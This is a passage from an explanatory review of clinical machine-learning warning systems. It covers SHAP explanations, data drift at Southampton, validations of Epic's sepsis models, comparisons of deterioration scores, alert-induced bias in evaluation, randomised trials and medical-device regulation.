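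If these effects stayed the same, predictions with explanations would do worse than predictions alone for any model that was right less than about 58% of the time. The Wuhan rule was right for 49% of the Dutch patients. Doctors may be harder to persuade than the public, but an experiment with a model that works well can't show that explanations will protect patients from a poor model's mistakes.

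The type of data could also matter. Heat maps show which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not what in those parts mattered, and Nicolson and colleagues cite research showing that many such maps don't depend on the model they are meant to explain. A SHAP plot names the variables, so a doctor might spot a fault more easily in a model that uses tabular data, but none of these experiments gave doctors SHAP plots from a model with a known fault. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* came closer by keeping the recommended insulin dose and shuffling the contributions between features. However, it did so in only 10 cases, and the doses were reasonable, so it didn't test whether a faithful explanation helps doctors notice a bad dose.

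In all of these experiments, the doctors worked on simulated patients or past records, so no patient's treatment depended on their answers. They also had time to read, though in Vienna the median time per patient fell from 198 seconds for the first patient to 152 for the last. On a ward with dozens of alarms a day, doctors would probably give each explanation less attention.

### Explanations as a tool for developers

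Developers use explanations under better conditions than clinicians, because they can study thousands of predictions at once, compare them with outcomes, and remove a suspicious variable and retrain the model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model trained on MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital, in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. The visit reflects what staff and relatives already know, and the prediction would fail in a hospital with different customs or fewer priests. This isn't strict label leakage, because the visit happens before the death.

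A SHAP ranking would show developers such a variable, as it would the diagnostic codes that inflated results in MIMIC-IV. But developers still have to know when and why staff record each item.

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests a more systematic search. Developers list the features that contribute most to correct alarms, false alarms, missed events and correct reassurances, then compare the four groups. If one feature dominates the false alarms, they can check how the hospital records it. The checklist warns that the same features may dominate correct and incorrect predictions, in which case the comparison won't reveal the cause of the errors. Nicolson and colleagues also cite research in which explanations were ineffective at finding false correlations, so a SHAP ranking with no suspicious features doesn't prove that a model is free of them.

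### Tracking change in a Southampton emergency department

SHAP values can also help developers notice that patients have changed since the model was trained. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, studied an XGBoost model that predicts, at triage, whether an emergency patient will need to be admitted to hospital. They trained it on 40,309 visits to Southampton General Hospital and tested it on 37,367 later visits, nearly all before the pandemic, and on 4,726 visits from the first national lockdown, which began on 23 March 2020.

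The AUROC fell from 0.856 (95% confidence interval 0.852 to 0.859) to 0.826 (0.814 to 0.837). Average precision rose because the hospital was admitting a larger share of its patients. At the same recall, the model raised more false alarms among patients who went home, but anyone who monitored precision alone would have thought it had improved.

Duckworth and colleagues tracked each feature's share of the explanation week by week to see what had changed. For each patient, they divided the absolute value of each feature's SHAP value by the sum of all the absolute values. If breathing rate contributes +0.6, age −0.3 and mode of arrival +0.3, their shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. Using shares stops a general rise in admissions from making every feature look more important.

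Breathing rate and mode of arrival became more important to the model's predictions during the pandemic, and the recorded complaint became less important. Fewer people walked in with minor injuries, so arrival by ambulance was more informative. The hospital's software had no category for COVID-19 at first, and staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and put the breathing symptoms in another field. They also recorded vital signs for a larger share of patients. So some of the apparent change in patients was a change in record-keeping, and SHAP values alone could not distinguish the two.

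In the first weeks of March, the importance of some features had shifted but the AUROC had not clearly fallen. Duckworth and colleagues therefore suggest that tracking SHAP values could give early warning that a model needs retraining. Simple counts of visits and missing values had also changed by then, but SHAP has the advantage of giving more weight to changes in the features the model relies on. SHAP tracking can also raise false alarms. Breathing rate became more important in December 2019 as well, possibly because of flu, while the model's performance stayed stable.

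The method detects data drift, a change in the patients' recorded characteristics, but it can miss concept drift, a change in how those characteristics relate to the outcome. If doctors began sending home patients they would previously have admitted, the model's predictions and SHAP values would stay the same, but more of the predictions would be wrong. Lundberg and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on hospital procedures by explaining the model's error, but that requires outcomes. An emergency department soon knows whom it has admitted, so it can check the predictions directly. Tracking SHAP values without outcomes is more useful for a model of death within 30 days, because a hospital would otherwise wait a month to learn that something had changed.

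## Warning systems observed in hospital use

When a hospital turns on a warning system, researchers can study effects that past records don't show, such as whether staff respond to alarms and whether fewer patients die. Most of this evidence comes from American hospitals and concerns sepsis or general deterioration, not circulatory failure. Much of it involves models from Epic Systems, whose record software more than half of American hospitals use.

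### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model, a logistic regression, in 2018. The model updates each patient's score (0 to 100) several times an hour. According to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by the time a University of Michigan team published an independent test in 2021.

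The Michigan study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within the company's recommended range, it raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, about one for every 38 patients with an alert.

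Epic replied that the Michigan team had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company also said that the model might have helped those 183 patients. That last point is fair, but the threshold argument is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but increased the share of missed cases, which was already two thirds, and the AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold.

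The two sides had also measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays. They looked for the first sign that staff suspected sepsis (antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test) and discarded the model's predictions made after it.

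| Predictions included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model ranked patients no better than chance before staff had acted. Some of the drop may be because the model has less information early in a stay. But one of its inputs was antibiotic orders, which record the doctor's own suspicion. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had taken at least one of these steps before the patient met the criteria, so they would have learned little from most alerts that depended on those steps.

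Staff may also stop paying attention to such alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023.

### The boosted version and local training

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records before turning it on. Epic also changed the outcome it predicts to Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Researchers usually count an infection as suspected when staff have ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody tests or treats does not count as a case, as with lactate in Bern.

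*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
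| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, so this time the independent results broadly agreed with the developer's. The new model did better than the old one at every site; on the same patients, the old model's AUROCs were 0.65 to 0.84. The new model kept most of its advantage when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before staff ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

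The thresholds varied widely even after local tuning. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department, probably because infections patients already have on arrival are easier to recognise than those that develop during a complicated stay.

The 60% recall figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower recall there from 60% to about 42%, although doctors may have recognised many of them on arrival.

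False alarms remain a problem. Staff would have to check or silence 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the hospital, to find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy of the model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing the scores to staff. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 for the same scores under other standard definitions. Case mix also had a large effect. About two thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers excluded predictions made after the first lactate order.

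In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a team at three hospitals near Boston tested the version without local training. Its AUROC was 0.86 when the team used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they assessed the predictions hour by hour. In the hourly assessment, there were about 24 false alerts for each correct one. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each alarm reduced the AUROC to 0.53, because an early false alarm could suppress a later correct one.

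Tuttle and colleagues argue that scoring whole stays makes such models look too good, partly because patients without sepsis often leave within hours, which gives the model little time to raise a false alarm. The difference is in the same direction as in the other studies, but its size does not match, since Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for single predictions over the same eight-hour period. Local training may explain part of this gap. The two teams also calculated the measure differently, and neither compared a tuned model with an untuned one on the same patients.

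### Six warning scores at seven hospitals

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores in 362,926 encounters at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The scores were meant to detect any serious deterioration on an ordinary ward, which the researchers defined as death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. This happened in 4.6% of encounters.

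Three of the six scores were commercial AI products: the Rothman Index, the Epic Deterioration Index and eCART, which uses gradient boosting. The other three, including the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), were simple point scores that staff can calculate by hand. The table shows three of the six scores at high-risk thresholds chosen to give each about the same specificity.

| | eCART | NEWS | Epic Deterioration Index |
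|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.895 | 0.829 | 0.808 |
| Precision per observation | 23.3% | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| Patients with an alert | 12.9% | 14.2% | 10.5% |
| Deteriorating patients caught | 76.1% | 67.3% | 53.7% |
| Median warning time (hours) | 11 | 8 | 1 |

At a lower threshold, eCART caught almost as many deteriorating patients as NEWS but flagged 41,540 fewer people. It had the highest AUROC at all seven hospitals, from 0.866 to 0.931. These included large academic centres and small community hospitals, so one boosted model can work well in varied hospitals. However, all seven belong to one health system in the north-eastern United States.

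eCART also uses dozens of inputs that the point scores lack, including trends over the previous day, so boosting may not be the main reason for its lead. A commercial AI product can do worse than a point score that a nurse can add up on paper, as the Epic index did.

Edelson and Churpek hold a patent on eCART and receive royalties, and Edelson is affiliated with the company AgileMD and owns shares in it. They calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from the records, whereas the two other AI scores had been running live, so staff who acted on those scores could have changed what happened to the patient. The results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts, which makes this problem less worrying, but a comparison by researchers without a financial interest would be stronger evidence.

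### How an alarm changes the data used to judge it

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients would deteriorate, and so would 10 of the other 900. If staff never see the alarms, precision is 40% and recall is 80%. If staff see the alarms and treatment prevents half of the 40 events, only 20 flagged patients deteriorate. The model's predictions are the same and 20 patients avoid deterioration, but precision falls to 20%, recall to 67%, and the AUROC of the yes-or-no alarm from 0.87 to 0.79.

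Retraining the model on these records makes the problem worse, because the new model underestimates the risk that patients with the same warning signs would face without treatment.

Alerts can also bias results in a model's favor. If an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient may count as a sepsis case because of the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no change in the frequency of sepsis after the new model replaced the old one, which suggests that the effect was small, but the old model also sent alerts, which could already have raised that frequency. If the outcome is transfer to intensive care, an alarm can likewise count as correct because it prompted the transfer.

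*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a study at Stanford, estimated the effect of acting on the Epic Deterioration Index. It used regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, but only the group above the threshold triggers alerts. Among 9,938 patients, the alerts and the teamwork that followed them reduced the combined rate of emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points. Because of this reduction, someone who used the same records simply to test the index's accuracy might conclude that higher scores meant lower risk.

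Emergency calls could fall even if patients are no healthier, because a nurse has less need to call the emergency team when an alert has already brought a doctor to the bedside. The estimate also applies only to patients close to the threshold.

### Trials and before-and-after studies

A randomised trial avoids these problems by comparing patients' outcomes instead of checking whether each alarm was right. Researchers assign the warnings at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and the result includes any harm from alarm fatigue or unnecessary treatment. They often randomise whole wards, because staff who learn from alerts about some patients may treat others differently too.

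The strongest result so far comes from CONCERN, a machine-learning system that uses nurses' records. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in units without it, a difference of one death per 250 patients. Patients in units with the system also had shorter stays.

CONCERN was designed to use how often patients are measured, so its warnings partly repeat what a patient's nurse already suspects. Sarah Rossetti, one of its developers, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system makes nurses' instincts visible to the whole care team. CONCERN would need to be tested again in any hospital where nurses keep records differently.

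Two other randomised studies also had favourable results. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested alerts that used heart tracings to identify patients at high risk of death. The study included 39 physicians and 15,965 patients and met its primary outcome. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, a randomised study of sepsis alerts in the emergency department reported that patients received antibiotics earlier, though this does not necessarily mean that fewer died. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* presents the MetroHealth study as a test of Epic's first model. If it was, a model that ranked patients poorly in Michigan could still speed up treatment in a hospital with a good plan for responding to its alerts.

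The evidence on deaths is weaker for sepsis alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, notes that it comes from non-randomised studies. One study of TREWS, a warning system from Johns Hopkins University, found 18.7% lower mortality among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. But staff may respond faster when a patient is obviously ill or a shift has enough nurses, and both can affect survival regardless of the alert. The review therefore rated the study at serious risk of bias. A before-and-after study of another sepsis model found a 17% reduction in mortality, after adjusting for case mix, season and longer-term trends.

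A 2026 study of the Epic Deterioration Index covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey. After the hospitals introduced automatic alerts, deaths in this group fell from 23.1% to 18.6% (Perry, 2026, *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*). Emergency teams attended 37.5% of these patients' hospital stays, up from 25.3% (Becker's Hospital Review, *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*).

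The same index did worse than NEWS at Yale. The hospitals may have gained more from faster responses than from accurate predictions. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the researchers credit staff training and teamwork as well as the alerts. Other improvements in care over the same years could have contributed. The makeup of the high-risk group may also have changed. If staff began measuring vital signs more often, more patients with a brief abnormal reading would have entered the group, and its death rate would have fallen even if care had stayed the same.

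These studies test a whole programme of alerts, training and emergency teams, so even a good trial can't show how much the prediction model contributed. To find out, researchers would have to compare two models, such as eCART and NEWS, within the same programme.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial that will introduce cardiac arrest warnings at several South Korean hospitals in random order. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, a medical AI company. For circulatory failure, the planned BEACON trial in Bern should show whether the successors of circEWS help patients.

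### What hospitals should require before and during use

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from Epic's first sepsis model. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, a 2021 editorial by Habib, Lin and Grant, is subtitled "The Importance of External Validation". Youssef and colleagues use the same case to argue against aiming for a model that works everywhere, and they welcome Epic's move to local training.

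One argument for external validation before use is that it is independent of the developer. Epic's figures for its first model came from three health systems, and an outside test showed that they applied poorly to Michigan. A published test also lets a hospital reject a poor product without spending months on it, and a comparison like the one at Yale shows whether a free point score would do better. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them locally, so a rule that relied on each hospital's own checks might leave many patients unprotected.

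Small hospitals would also find these checks hard to do. The two smallest hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues together had 102 cases in five and a half months, and only 19 under one of the other definitions of sepsis. With so few cases, a hospital could not tell a modest decline in performance from chance variation.

Youssef and colleagues reply that researchers usually choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will buy the model. There is no accepted measure of whether two hospitals are similar enough, and hospitals with similar patients may still organise care differently. If a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want an explanation. They propose recurring local validation instead, with a silent test before launch and retraining when performance falls. This follows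 the routine that software companies use for their own models.

The thresholds in the study by Wong and colleagues support this view, because no external test could have shown that Michigan should use 14 and Emory 37. But the silent test is reliable only before launch. Once staff respond to alerts, their treatment affects the results of every later check, and Wong and colleagues say this problem has no standard solution. They could not run both Epic models silently because the hospitals relied on the alerts. A hospital that wants reliable checks later might have to withhold some alerts at random, which is hard to justify once staff believe the alerts save lives.

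A hospital therefore has good reason to ask for independent results to choose a model, and a silent local test to set the threshold and count the alarms staff would have to answer.

### Reporting standards and regulation

Two checklists set standards for research on these models. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists what researchers should report about a prediction model and its performance, and Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues followed it. It doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy, so a study can follow it fully even if the model is useless. PROBAST+AI (2025) updates the checklist that reviewers used to judge COVID-19 models, but hospitals can still buy a model that gets a poor rating.

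In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision software from the rules for medical devices if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This gives developers a legal reason to explain their models. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in 2022 guidance that software that uses patient records to detect deterioration and alert staff is a medical device. Adding a SHAP chart to such an alarm would therefore not alone exempt it.

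Enforcement has been limited. Edelson and colleagues found in 2024 that the FDA had cleared only two early warning scores of this kind, eCART and the Rothman Index. The Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available, had not been through formal review. Critics object that the FDA often clears AI products because they resemble older devices without AI, and doesn't require a peer-reviewed test of the model. The FDA has since cleared a sepsis warning device from Bayesian Health, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*.

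The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to evaluate a device clinically before they sell it and to keep collecting data on its performance afterwards. However, a manufacturer's average across many hospitals can hide poor results at one of them.
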